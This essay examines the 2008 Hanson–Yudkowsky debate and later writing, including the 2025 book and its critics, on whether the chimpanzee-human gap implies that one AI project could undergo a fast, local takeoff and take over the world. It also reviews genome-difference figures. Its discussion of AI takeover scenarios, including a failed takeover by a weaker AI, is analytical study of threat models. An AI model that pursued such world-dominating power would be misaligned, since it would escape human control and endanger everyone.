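# The chimpanzee-to-human jump as evidence for a sudden, local AI takeoff in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

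## The 2008 debate and what "localized hard takeoff" meant

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how machine intelligence would arrive. It ran mainly on a blog in 2008, and readers can follow it in their e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both men expected machines to eventually do most of the world's thinking. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could get so far ahead of everyone else that it would in effect control the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely, and one of his arguments came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had the same ancestors until a few million years ago, yet humans now dominate the planet and chimpanzees depend on them for their survival.

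### How the exchange ran

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and, according to Reason magazine's page on him, worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main concern there was "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals would stay good for people however powerful it became. The two shared Overcoming Bias, a blog about correcting one's own biases that began in November 2006. It had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

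Hanson started the first round on 20 June 2008 with *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). By "singularity" he meant a jump to a much faster rate of growth, and he asked what earlier jumps suggested about the next one. He also addressed an existing worry that an AI in somebody's basement might grow powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. He wrote that the earlier jumps pointed to only moderate inequality between the first to get there and the rest. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", which sketched the history of life as a succession of processes for finding good designs, first natural selection and then human thought. Hanson answered the same day, complaining among other things that Yudkowsky had so far said nothing about how unequal the transition would be.

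The main series began on 12 November, when Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools each of which helps to improve the others. The company keeps the improvements to itself and emerges only when it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The next day he gave a real example. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, saw in 1962 that computer tools could speed up the making of better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals a working system with hypertext and video conferencing. The team was as well placed as any group to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but it displaced nobody, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, which usually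 come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should be any different.

Much of what Yudkowsky wrote over the following month answered that question. He argued that Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains as before, whereas an AI might rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, then use the improved version for the next rewrite. Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had suggested that a machine smarter than its makers would also be better than they were at designing machines, and had called the result an "intelligence explosion". Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. By mid-December the series had wound down, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had persuaded the other.

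Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson; afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson called this a "win", in quotation marks, and added that contrarians usually win such debates. The vote is poor evidence for either side, since both lost supporters and most of the movement was to undecided. Two years later MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published the e-book, which adds a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky on the same question.

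### A rise that is both fast and local

Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement" of 1 December 2008 states the disputed scenario most clearly. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed "AI go FOOM". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "FOOM" meant an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. "Local" meant that the rise would happen inside one AI or one project while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. "Hard takeoff" was the usual name for the fast part, so a localized hard takeoff is a hard takeoff by a single system. In 2011 Yudkowsky described the same scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement".

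Ten days after that definition, Yudkowsky loosened the time limit. In "What I Think, If Not Why" he wrote that the core argument did not need a one-week rise and would work just as well with a foom that took two years. Hanson objected that if others could see the AI after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that he was still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". In this scenario, speed matters largely because it leaves rivals and governments no time to copy the leader or stop it. A slower rise can have the same effect if it stays hidden or out of reach.

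They also had to sort out how large a rise they were discussing. Hanson guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to world-dominating, and he took Yudkowsky to mean that this would happen in roughly a week. He was measuring capability by something like economic output, and reasoned that whatever takes over the world has to outweigh billions of people. Yudkowsky said the figure didn't sound right. He pictured some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology, and more growth after that.

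Hanson expected something close to a takeoff that was fast but not local. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he argued that machines able to do most mental work could cut the time in which the world economy doubles from about 15 years to somewhere between a week and a month. The speedup he took from history was 60- to 250-fold, which would instead give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. Hanson remarked on the blog that the published opening was bolder than the last draft he had sent in, which said only that such a discontinuity "may" come. He also thought that the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, computer models copied part by part from scanned human brains, while Yudkowsky thought hand-written AI was more likely.

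Hanson and Yudkowsky both forecast very rapid growth, but they disagreed about who would do the growing. Yudkowsky wrote that most critics of the scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson agreed. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, he did call Yudkowsky's growth mathematics unpersuasive, because in real economies dozens of factors speed each other up and the total still usually grows at a steady exponential rate. "But the real sticking point seems to be locality," he wrote. He could imagine a whole sector of AI developers, with shared standards and paying customers, growing very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one of them "zooming vastly ahead" of the others.

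If one system takes off alone, its goals determine what happens to everyone else, and nobody gets a second chance to set them. That is why Yudkowsky cared so much about getting an AI's values right before it became powerful. If the gains spread across many firms and many AIs, existing institutions such as property, contract, insurance and law can still play a role, and Hanson trusted those institutions much more than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs kept pace with one another, they might leave humans behind as a group. That is separate from the claim that takeoff would be local, and the chimpanzee comparison bears on both.

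Hanson thought the local scenario was unlikely but possible. In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, he listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should be working out how to make it friendly. He put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. That guess was probably low, since Yudkowsky wrote two weeks later that a foom was "likely". At Jane Street, Hanson told the audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on the problem, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

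### Architecture and content

Late in the series, Hanson traced the dispute over locality to a question about what makes a mind good. He used *architecture* for a system's most important and least modular features, and *content* for the many small features that people can add or remove one at a time.

A phone has both content and architecture. Its apps, maps and contacts are content. There are millions of them, made by all sorts of people, and deleting one doesn't affect the others. The operating system and the chip layout are architecture. There are few of these, everything else depends on them, and changing one can improve or break the whole phone at once. If phones got better mainly by gathering apps, no maker would get far ahead, because a good app soon turns up on every phone. For one maker to get far ahead, the gains would have to come from the chip and the operating system, each new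 design would have to make the next one easier to find, and competitors would have to be unable to copy any of the designs.

Hanson thought that AI would improve the way phones do in the first case. He asked readers to suppose there were twenty deep insights into architecture, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so helped its builders reach the next. Together they would multiply its power by about a million (2 to the power of 20), and he considered even that "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that a store of things already learned is no substitute for the ability to learn many things.

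Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about Cyc, Doug Lenat's long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts, mostly by hand. Hanson admired it and doubted that its design choices mattered nearly as much as its size. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it and it ran on a computer as big as the Moon. As an analogy, he said that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. In his view, the chimpanzee lacks the kind of brain that could use the fact, and more signs would not help.

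Hanson granted that evolution may well have left plenty of room for better designs, but he reasonably asked whether there was any evidence that natural selection had ever found a series of powerful architectural insights. The origin of humans is the obvious place to look for such evidence.

### The split between humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees descend from an extinct ape that was neither, and both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. Phrases such as "the chimpanzee-to-human jump", or Yudkowsky's image of the human brain as icing on "a chimpanzee cake", use the living chimpanzee as a stand-in for that ancestor. This is convenient but imperfect, because some of the differences between the two species arose in the chimpanzee lineage.

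The human and chimpanzee lines are usually thought to have split about five to seven million years ago. *Evolution of human intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, dates the earliest fossils of hominins, the members of the human line since the split, to the same period. The split must be older than these fossils, which include *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*. Yudkowsky used a round figure of five million years. Hanson dated the first animal brains to some 600 million years ago, so the human line has been separate for only about one per cent of the time that brains have been evolving.

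According to the argument from chimpanzees, the biological change that set humans apart was small, because humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor a few million years ago and still share most of their DNA. That change gave humans, but not chimpanzees, power over the whole planet. A small advance in AI design might therefore give one AI project a similar lead over all the others.

The conclusion depends on five steps, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting the rest:

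1. The biological change really was small, whether one counts genes, compares the anatomy of the two brains or looks at the time available.
2. Improvements to the brain went on paying off all the way up to the human level, and did not become steadily harder to turn into extra ability.
3. The change in the brain did most of the work. Hanson's reply was that culture and accumulated knowledge made the difference, which would make the human advantage largely a matter of content.
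4. The origin of humans is a better guide to AI than the coming of farming or industry, two later jumps in growth whose benefits spread much more widely.
5. Rival AI projects would be about as badly placed to copy a leader, or to profit from trading with it, as chimpanzees were with humans.

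## Yudkowsky's argument that a few changes crossed a threshold

Yudkowsky never set out the chimpanzee argument in one place. He built it up across several posts in 2008 and the live debate of 2011, often while arguing about something else. Put together, it has five premises, an intermediate conclusion (step 4) and a final one (step 7):

1. Natural selection acted on the human line with roughly constant force. Nothing was driving it towards a species that would take over the planet.
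2. The human and chimpanzee lines parted only a few million years ago, which left time for only modest changes to the brain.
3. Those changes had enormous effects. Humans built a technological civilization and chimpanzees did not.
4. So there is a threshold somewhere between an ape's mind and a human's, a point past which a small further improvement in design yields a very large gain in capability.
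5. The threshold comes from the nature of thinking, and not from some peculiarity of apes or of natural selection, so the designers of an AI will run into it too.
6. AI projects develop largely apart from one another, as species do, and one project will cross the threshold before the rest.
7. So that project may pull far ahead of everyone else, even if its design was only slightly better than theirs to begin with.

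In his June 2008 reply to Hanson, which the debate e-book reprints as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky called natural selection and human thought "optimization processes" because both find rare good designs in a large space of possibilities. Animal brains had achieved little by this standard. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither worked out how, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Human brains could design almost anything and pass designs on to be improved. If selection pressed no harder on human ancestors than on other animals, the sudden change in results must come from the space of designs that selection was searching. The reasoning up to step 4 is like that of a cyclist who pedals at a steady rate, suddenly speeds up, and concludes that the road has begun to slope downhill. In 2011 Yudkowsky drew the curve in the air with his hand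 as a flat line, a steep rise, then another flat line.

### Possible or probable

In *Surprised by Brains*, a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe without ever seeing an intelligent being. They argue about what hominins might do with their new brains and language. The Believer thinks that many brains, each building on the work of others, will design complex machines far faster than evolution can. The Skeptic asks whether this means about 50 per cent faster, and is incredulous when the Believer says a thousand times faster. The Skeptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that hominins have so far produced hand axes, which are much less impressive than a dividing cell. Yudkowsky makes fun of both characters. Even the Believer, who is trying to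 be bold, predicts only that a billion years from now brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years.

The Skeptic then asks why chimpanzees would be left out, since they share nearly all of their genome with hominins and so should be nearly as good at trading ideas. The Believer suggests that extra brain complexity might improve ability in sudden jumps, and offers several guesses why. Learning in childhood might compound like interest. Slightly better powers of abstraction might make the search for new ideas much faster. A brain strong enough to control itself might set off a feedback loop. Thinking might contain a critical threshold, so that "a single missing gear" makes the difference between walking and flying. Or hominins might have started down a steep slope of many successive changes that chimpanzees had not yet begun. The Believer adds that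 all of these might be true at once and multiply each other.

A reader asked how this differed from a surface analogy, an argument from outward resemblance, which Yudkowsky had criticised in Hanson's work. Yudkowsky agreed that it was one, and said that if it had proved anything the debate would have been over. In another comment under *Surprised by Brains*, he said its main purpose was to avoid absurdity bias, the habit of dismissing an outcome because it sounds ridiculous. He wrote that AIs are not like humans and that their arrival would not be like the arrival of human intelligence. He said he was choosing his analogies using knowledge that the analogies themselves did not contain. Another reader called the dialogue a brilliant parable about what is possible, with no bearing on what is probable.

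On 3 December 2008 Hanson argued in "Test Near, Apply Far" that people should try out new concepts on familiar cases before trusting them on remote ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts that had already proved themselves. Hanson answered that it was hard to know what evidence such forecasters would have had, and that some of them might well not have had enough to do a decent job. This is a real concession, because it means that a sensible rule for ordinary forecasting could have failed on an event as important as this one. But it doesn't favour Yudkowsky's forecast over any other strange one. Somebody could have made equally startling predictions about crows or octopuses, and the Skeptic would have been right to reject them.

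### A missing gear or a run of changes

Yudkowsky went on to use both kinds of explanation in the Believer's list. In "Cascades, Cycles, Insight", posted on 24 November, he attributed the human advantage to a cascade, a run of improvements in which each makes the next easier to reach. He offered what he called an unoriginal guess at the sequence. Apes already had to model the minds of other apes. Hominins got better at this, which gave them better models of themselves, and these supported recursion (thoughts about thoughts), which made language possible. Language led to politics, politics favored those who could outwit their rivals, and wit became attractive to mates. He did not insist on the details, but he argued that no single improvement had put humans ahead and that chimpanzees had never started on the series. "We fell up the stairs," he wrote, meaning that a species that makes one such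 improvement becomes more likely to make the next.

Eight days later, in "Hard Takeoff", he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, as in a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear goes in. He also acknowledged that evolution can't literally leave one gear out of an otherwise finished machine, because every earlier version had to work without it. At the 2011 debate he gave the arithmetic behind this, though he was making a different point. If a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, then only about one person in a thousand has all ten. The organ can therefore spread only if its parts spread one by one, each already useful. So the last gear was either a small change or the last in a series of small changes, which makes the gear explanation nearly the same as the cascade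 explanation.

The post on cascades also gives a third analogy, which fits gradual evolution better than a gear does. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team made the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. It grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The finished pile ran at a k of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. In an almost identical pile with a k of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. The outcome changed abruptly even though the pile grew a little at a time and no part was ever missing. For the analogy to explain human origins, something in evolving apes must have fed back on itself as neutrons do, and Yudkowsky did not identify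 it. He left the application to AI as an exercise for the reader.

It matters a good deal for AI which of these is right. If general intelligence lacks one part until the very end, work on AI will look disappointing until a team finds that part and jumps ahead with little warning. But a single part is also easy to steal or rediscover, and a rival who had everything else would need nothing more. A cascade would give more warning, because outsiders could see the stages in between, and rivals could join at any stage unless the whole run happened quickly inside one project.

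The human cascade is also harder to apply to AI. Yudkowsky guessed that it ran through group living, politics and the choice of mates, and AI development doesn't depend on these. He admitted that predicting which improvements will cascade looked very difficult. He expected a cascade in AI because of a separate argument about insight. People look for ideas related to a good one, and one deep idea, such as calculus, can make a huge range of problems easier to solve, so ideas should cascade more readily than genes. This is plausible, but the chimpanzee comparison is not evidence for it.

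The cascade also weakens premise 1. Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection had not sped up in the human line, and that hominins had climbed the stairs while "walking at a constant rate". But in the same post he wrote that politics increased the selection pressure for outwitting others. The two claims are compatible if the total amount of selection stayed the same while more of it went towards intelligence. In that case, some of the sudden gain could reflect stronger selection for intelligence.

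Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that the decisive change was in motivation, and that more curious individuals might have used the same brainpower in different directions. In that case, he wrote in "Hard Takeoff", we shouldn't expect to see the jump in the development of an AI, though an AI would be more effective at earlier stages than evolutionary history suggests.

At the live debate, a woman in the audience suggested that the number of improvements might not matter much, because if each one made the next that much easier, a long series would quickly look like just one or two. Hanson replied that the issue was how widely the improvements happened, and gave the example of programming languages, which improve faster when many people use them. His question is the better one for the dispute over locality, because even a very fast cascade produces no single winner if everybody takes part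 in it.

### How sure Yudkowsky was

In June 2008 Yudkowsky described his historical comparisons as "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. In November he wrote that the transition from primate to human intelligence had involved a cascade, but that this was a sample of one, produced by a process very different from human thought. In "Hard Takeoff" he cited the similar anatomy of chimpanzee and human brains and the sudden sophistication of Cro-Magnon artifacts as evidence for a threshold. He called the evidence only a light suggestion, because the time since the two lineages split was long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation. He also said that all of this might be completely inapplicable to AIs that programmers build.

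Six days after that, in "True Sources of Disagreement", he relied on the comparison much more. The post contains his image of icing on a chimpanzee cake, and in it he also wrote that the world had "shattered" twice, with the first replicating molecule and again with human intelligence. Hanson was forecasting a future in which AIs would be much like people, only cheaper and more numerous, and Yudkowsky could not believe in it. He thought AI would bring increases in brain size and changes in design far greater than those between chimpanzee and human, and he didn't see how the world could fail to shatter a third time. This argument works only if the size of a change to a brain is a fair guide to the size of its effects. The chimpanzee comparison itself suggests otherwise, since a small change is supposed to have had a huge effect.

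By June 2011 Yudkowsky had dropped most of his qualifications. He told the Jane Street audience that there was very strong reason to expect a localized intelligence explosion, and that the comparison with chimpanzees gave "really strong information". Chimpanzees have skills that humans lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but they don't outperform humans in any field of science. Hanson repeated his point that a single project would need a great many architectural insights. Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two", and pointed to humans, whose new architecture had cut the time needed to generate content from millions of years to hours.

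Earlier in the same debate, Yudkowsky had guessed that researchers were about ten insights away from a working artificial mind. This is compatible with his figure of "one or two", since a mind could take ten insights to build and get its decisive advantage from the last one or two. He admitted that the estimate of ten was largely intuitive, and he gave no derivation for "one or two". Hanson granted that some architectural change might have given humans language and culture, and asked how many more such changes there were to find. His question is fair, because a threshold between apes and humans would not show that there is another above humans.

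In 2011 Yudkowsky cited much the same evidence as before, namely shared DNA, similar brain areas and the short time since humans and chimpanzees split, but he interpreted the short time differently. In 2008 he thought that five million years left room for a good deal of complex adaptation. In 2011 he said that there "simply has not been time" for any major change to brain architecture. The estimates he had cited earlier in the debate of how slowly natural selection works may have changed his mind. People also tend to make firmer statements in a live debate than in a blog post. Either way, he became much more confident without presenting much new evidence.

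At Jane Street he introduced what he called the "one wrong number" curve. Dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly does not connect a caller to nine-tenths of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he argued that getting nine-tenths of a human right likewise does not produce nine-tenths of a scientist. Hanson had already accepted this pattern for brain emulations, which would do nothing useful until they were nearly perfect and would then work as well as a person. He said that an emulation threshold could even give the first team a dangerous lead if computing happened to be very cheap, though he thought this relatively unlikely. He therefore accepted that thresholds were possible, but doubted that there had been an architectural one between apes and humans.

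The phone number analogy also assumes that ability jumped suddenly at a threshold. Comparing chimpanzees with humans can't show whether ability jumped or rose steeply but gradually, because every hominin species between the common ancestor and modern humans is extinct.

### From evolution to engineers

Yudkowsky answered the complaint that he had only one sample by saying that nearly everyone in the debate was reasoning from one sample in some way. That is true of most arguments about unprecedented events, but it is a weak defence. One case can establish that a small change in a brain can have vast consequences, but not how often this happens. People also single out the human line because it made the jump, while the lines that led to elephants, crows and octopuses produced clever animals but no civilization.

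Yudkowsky came close to stating a deeper version of this problem himself. In "True Sources of Disagreement" he wrote that if a smaller modification of a chimpanzee could have given rise to a technological civilization, "we would be having this conversation at that lower level of intelligence". He meant that human brains are barely good enough for civilization, which leaves plenty of room above them. This is a good argument if civilization appears quickly once brains allow it. But it also implies that the first beings able to discuss the matter will be just past the minimum for civilization, wherever that minimum lies and however smoothly minds improve on the way to it. Their closest living relatives will be below it, especially if the more intelligent species has wiped out everything in between. Observers would therefore tend to see a striking contrast between two species whether intelligence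 had risen suddenly or gradually.

Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate, later examined the effect of such selection with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They considered the related argument that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should manage it before long. They compared an imaginary universe where most planets with life eventually develop human-level intelligence with one where only one such planet in 10^1000 does. Every civilization in either universe will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, so people can't infer which universe they live in from the mere fact that human intelligence evolved.

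Selection of this kind only partly weakens the chimpanzee comparison. It can hide how lucky evolution was to find the right change, but it can't make a large change look small. If the biological difference between humans and chimpanzees really is slight, then a slight difference had great consequences, and step 4 still holds. Step 5 is more doubtful, because engineers may have to find the same small change, and a small change can be hard to find, just as a phone number is short but hard to guess.

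How much the selection effect matters depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers. All evolved observers come from planets where intelligence arose, so being on such a planet is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence favours theories on which many observers exist. This makes easy evolution of intelligence more likely than hard evolution by a factor of 10^1000, regardless of the fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom did not choose between the two assumptions, and looked for evidence that would still count under the first.

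Some of that evidence comes from timing. Shulman and Bostrom borrowed an illustration from Hanson in which a burglar has one hour to pick five locks that would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about the burglars who succeed. In a sample success, the three hardest locks take 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so the hundred-hour lock can't be told apart from the one-hour lock. A short time to success is thus poor evidence that a step was easy. But the hard steps also end up spread across the whole period available, and the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split are a tiny part of the Earth's 4.5 billion. Shulman and Bostrom therefore concluded with high confidence that at most one hard step fell within those six million years, where "hard" means that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. Their model assumes that each hard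 step has a constant chance of happening once the earlier ones are in place.

This result allows for one wildly improbable change, the gear, but rules out a cascade of changes that were each wildly improbable. Engineers should then face at most one obstacle of that severity between roughly ape-level and human-level AI. In a set of slides on the same subject, Shulman listed the possibilities that remain, given how often clever animals have evolved from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Human-level intelligence may follow fairly easily from there, it may be a hard step from the level of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses, or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. The hard-step case fits Yudkowsky's story about one project leaving the others behind, since rivals would be slow to find the same thing, but it also suggests that crossing the threshold could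 take a very long time.

Engineers, however, don't search as evolution does. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that natural selection was never directed at intelligence. A better brain uses more energy and slows maturation, and in a dangerous environment its owner may die before benefiting from it. Much of selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites, and a lineage can get stuck on a design that no small step improves. A designer can avoid much of this waste, which is a reason to expect faster progress than evolution made. There is also reason to expect smoother progress, because developers can work on the abilities they want from the start and should see them improve along the way. If nothing was selecting for science or engineering, apes could have stayed bad at both for millions of years and then improved abruptly once selection changed direction.

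Yudkowsky anticipated a different objection, that designers would make the easy improvements first and then slow down. In "Hard Takeoff" he dismissed this as implausible. He argued that diminishing returns would have to be exactly strong enough to make a self-improving system's progress gradual, and that there was no reason for them to set in at the human level rather than far above it. He was right that nothing singles out the human level as a ceiling. But his argument is about an AI improving itself, and the chimpanzee comparison adds little to it because no ape ever redesigned its own brain.

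### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that building a superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. The fullest version of the chimpanzee argument is in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* The page's answer is "Probably."

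Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the nuclear pile, where adding a little more uranium moves k, the neutron multiplication factor, smoothly past 1 and completely changes the result. They write that humans and chimpanzees look like evidence for "at least one threshold effect" in intelligence. In their account, the two brains have the same main parts, and the human brain has no special engineering module. It is a larger and "slightly upgraded" version of the same hardware, produced as ancestral brains gradually got slightly bigger and slightly better. They conclude that if a threshold effect can occur with humans, it can probably occur with AIs too.

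This version is more cautious than the one of 2011, and Yudkowsky and Soares no longer count insights. They don't know what carried humans over the threshold. They suggest that it may have been communication, abstract thought, something nobody has considered, or several factors that all had to be good enough at once. On step 5, they concede that language and science may have been turning points for humans but need not be for AIs, which have had some knowledge of both from the start. Other gaps, such as poor long-term memory, may be holding AIs back in ways that never hindered humans, and something may "click" when developers close them. An AI lab that finds the last piece might then pull far ahead of the others, as humans did with the other animals. The argument again depends on a missing gear, although the comparison with humans no longer indicates which gear to look for or how near it is.

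Human brains are three or four times larger than those of chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark in a note on the same page that AI models grow by such factors quickly. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is a thousandfold increase in four years, or about five fourfold increases. The models became far more useful, but OpenAI did not pull far ahead of its competitors. So extra size alone, on the scale that separated humans from chimpanzees, has not reproduced the human result. Some other ingredient may still be missing, but that idea is much harder to test.

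Yudkowsky and Soares also use the comparison differently in 2025, mainly as a reason to act early. In 2008 it had been part of the case that one AI would take over the world. They write that thresholds don't matter much to their main argument, which requires only that AIs keep improving until they surpass people, quickly or slowly, but that thresholds leave less time to react. They liken people who wait for AI to become visibly dangerous to an observer who sees early hominins making fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon. Human ancestors took millions of years to get that far and two days to travel the remaining half.

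In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier complained that the book's conclusions depend on a fast takeoff, yet it gives the idea two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. She argued that humanity gets a single attempt only if the dangerous AI is so unlike earlier systems that studying them teaches nothing useful. She added that AI progress had been fast but had followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky had once expected AIs to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but she wrote that by 2025 they had spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of the review by denying that his arguments needed a fast takeoff.

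Collier's point about Einstein is a fair test of one part of the old picture. That picture holds that the gap between apes and humans is much larger than any difference among humans, so an AI that has just passed the ape level should move quickly through the human range. Several years within that range are evidence against a very sharp threshold near its lower end, but they don't rule out a threshold elsewhere.

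*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a LessWrong post by a longtime reader of the magazine, defended the book. It argued that a failed takeover by a weaker AI might teach people something but would give them no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier replied in the comments and narrowed her claim. She said the book's certainty required a fairly radical break between earlier systems and the first AI with general human-level ability, though not necessarily the classic intelligence explosion. She thought there was a wide range of abilities at which AIs would outdo human experts and still be unable to take over the world by themselves. One commenter answered that the AI in the book's fictional scenario has no new kind of ability. In the commenter's view, it is better at solving problems than its predecessors, with a few general upgrades, and so becomes the first to succeed where they would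 have failed. The chimpanzee comparison has the same form, because it holds that a difference of degree in minds can produce a difference of kind in results. Collier's objection applies to that comparison too, because the result also depends on how hard the task is and on what everyone else does in the meantime.

The bolder claim of 2011, that a very small number of insights would be enough, still has defenders. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay whose subtitle repeats the phrase "brain in a box in a basement", mainly argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" has yet to be discovered. It cites the human brain as proof that such a core exists, and forecasts that an AI with it would need remarkably little computing power to train. The human brain proves that general intelligence can exist, but not that its core is simple. The best evidence for a simple core would be a small difference between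 human and ape brains.

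## How small the biological change was

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that the change was small is that humans share 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees. It is also his least useful, because the figure depends heavily on what counts as a difference, and most of the differences geneticists count have nothing to do with brains.

### What "95 per cent" measures

A human genome is a string of about three billion chemical letters, of four kinds. To compare it with a chimpanzee's, geneticists line up the matching stretches and look for differences. Sometimes the two species have a different letter at the same position, which is called a substitution. Sometimes one species has a run of one to several million letters that the other lacks. Whole blocks may also be duplicated or reversed.

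Estimates of the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees vary mainly because they leave out different things. The consortium that published the first draft of the chimpanzee genome in 2005 found substitutions at 1.23 per cent of the positions that lined up with the human genome, which is why people say the two species are "99 per cent the same". In 2002 the geneticist Roy Britten had looked at a much smaller sample and counted inserted and missing letters as well. Substitutions came to 1.4 per cent and inserted or missing letters to another 3.4, for a total of about 5 per cent, which matches the figure Yudkowsky used throughout the debate.

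Human and chimpanzee DNA is about 99 per cent identical when matching stretches are compared letter by letter, and about 90 per cent identical when extra and repeated stretches are also counted. Neither figure measures how much the differences affect the way the two species work.

Older estimates also left out a lot of DNA that researchers could not assemble. Early methods pieced a genome together from very short fragments, which did not work for repetitive DNA because fragments from different repeats look alike. According to *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution*, the first bonobo genome had more than 108,000 gaps, and researchers could not compare large parts of the great ape genomes.

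*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) filled in most of what was missing, with 215 of 290 chromosomes read from end to end in six species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two orangutans and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. Across all the apes, not just humans and chimpanzees, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of a genome either failed to align with another species' or did not match it one to one. People who now say that humans and chimpanzees are only about 85 per cent alike are subtracting a figure of this kind from 100. The lower end of the range gives 87.5.

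The subtraction counts every unaligned letter as a difference between species. Yoo and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the difficulty of aligning repeats, and much of the rest lies in regions that change very quickly. On average, 327 million letters of each ape lineage's genome, about a tenth of the total, are in stretches whose structure is specific to that lineage. Many of these stretches are in centromeres, where a dividing cell takes hold of its chromosomes, or in blocks of repeated sequence near the chromosome ends, though some contain plenty of genes. People also differ from one another, so *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* uses an alignment of twenty complete genomes, eight of them human, to separate what distinguishes humans as a species from what varies among people.

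The measured genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees grew in 2025 because geneticists could compare DNA that earlier studies had skipped. The two species still have very similar sets of genes, which are a better guide to how a body works than the total difference in DNA. Yoo and colleagues found counterparts for at least 99 per cent of human genes in the other apes. Each species has between 22,000 and 24,000 protein-coding genes, with slightly more than 1,000 gains, duplications or losses relative to humans.

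Even an exact percentage would be a poor measure of how far a design has changed, as Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson argued in 1975. They estimated that the average human protein was more than 99 per cent identical to its chimpanzee counterpart. They thought this difference was far too small to explain how different the two animals are, and suggested that the important changes were in when and where the body switches genes on. One change in a control sequence can alter a whole organ, even though millions of other substitutions have no effect.

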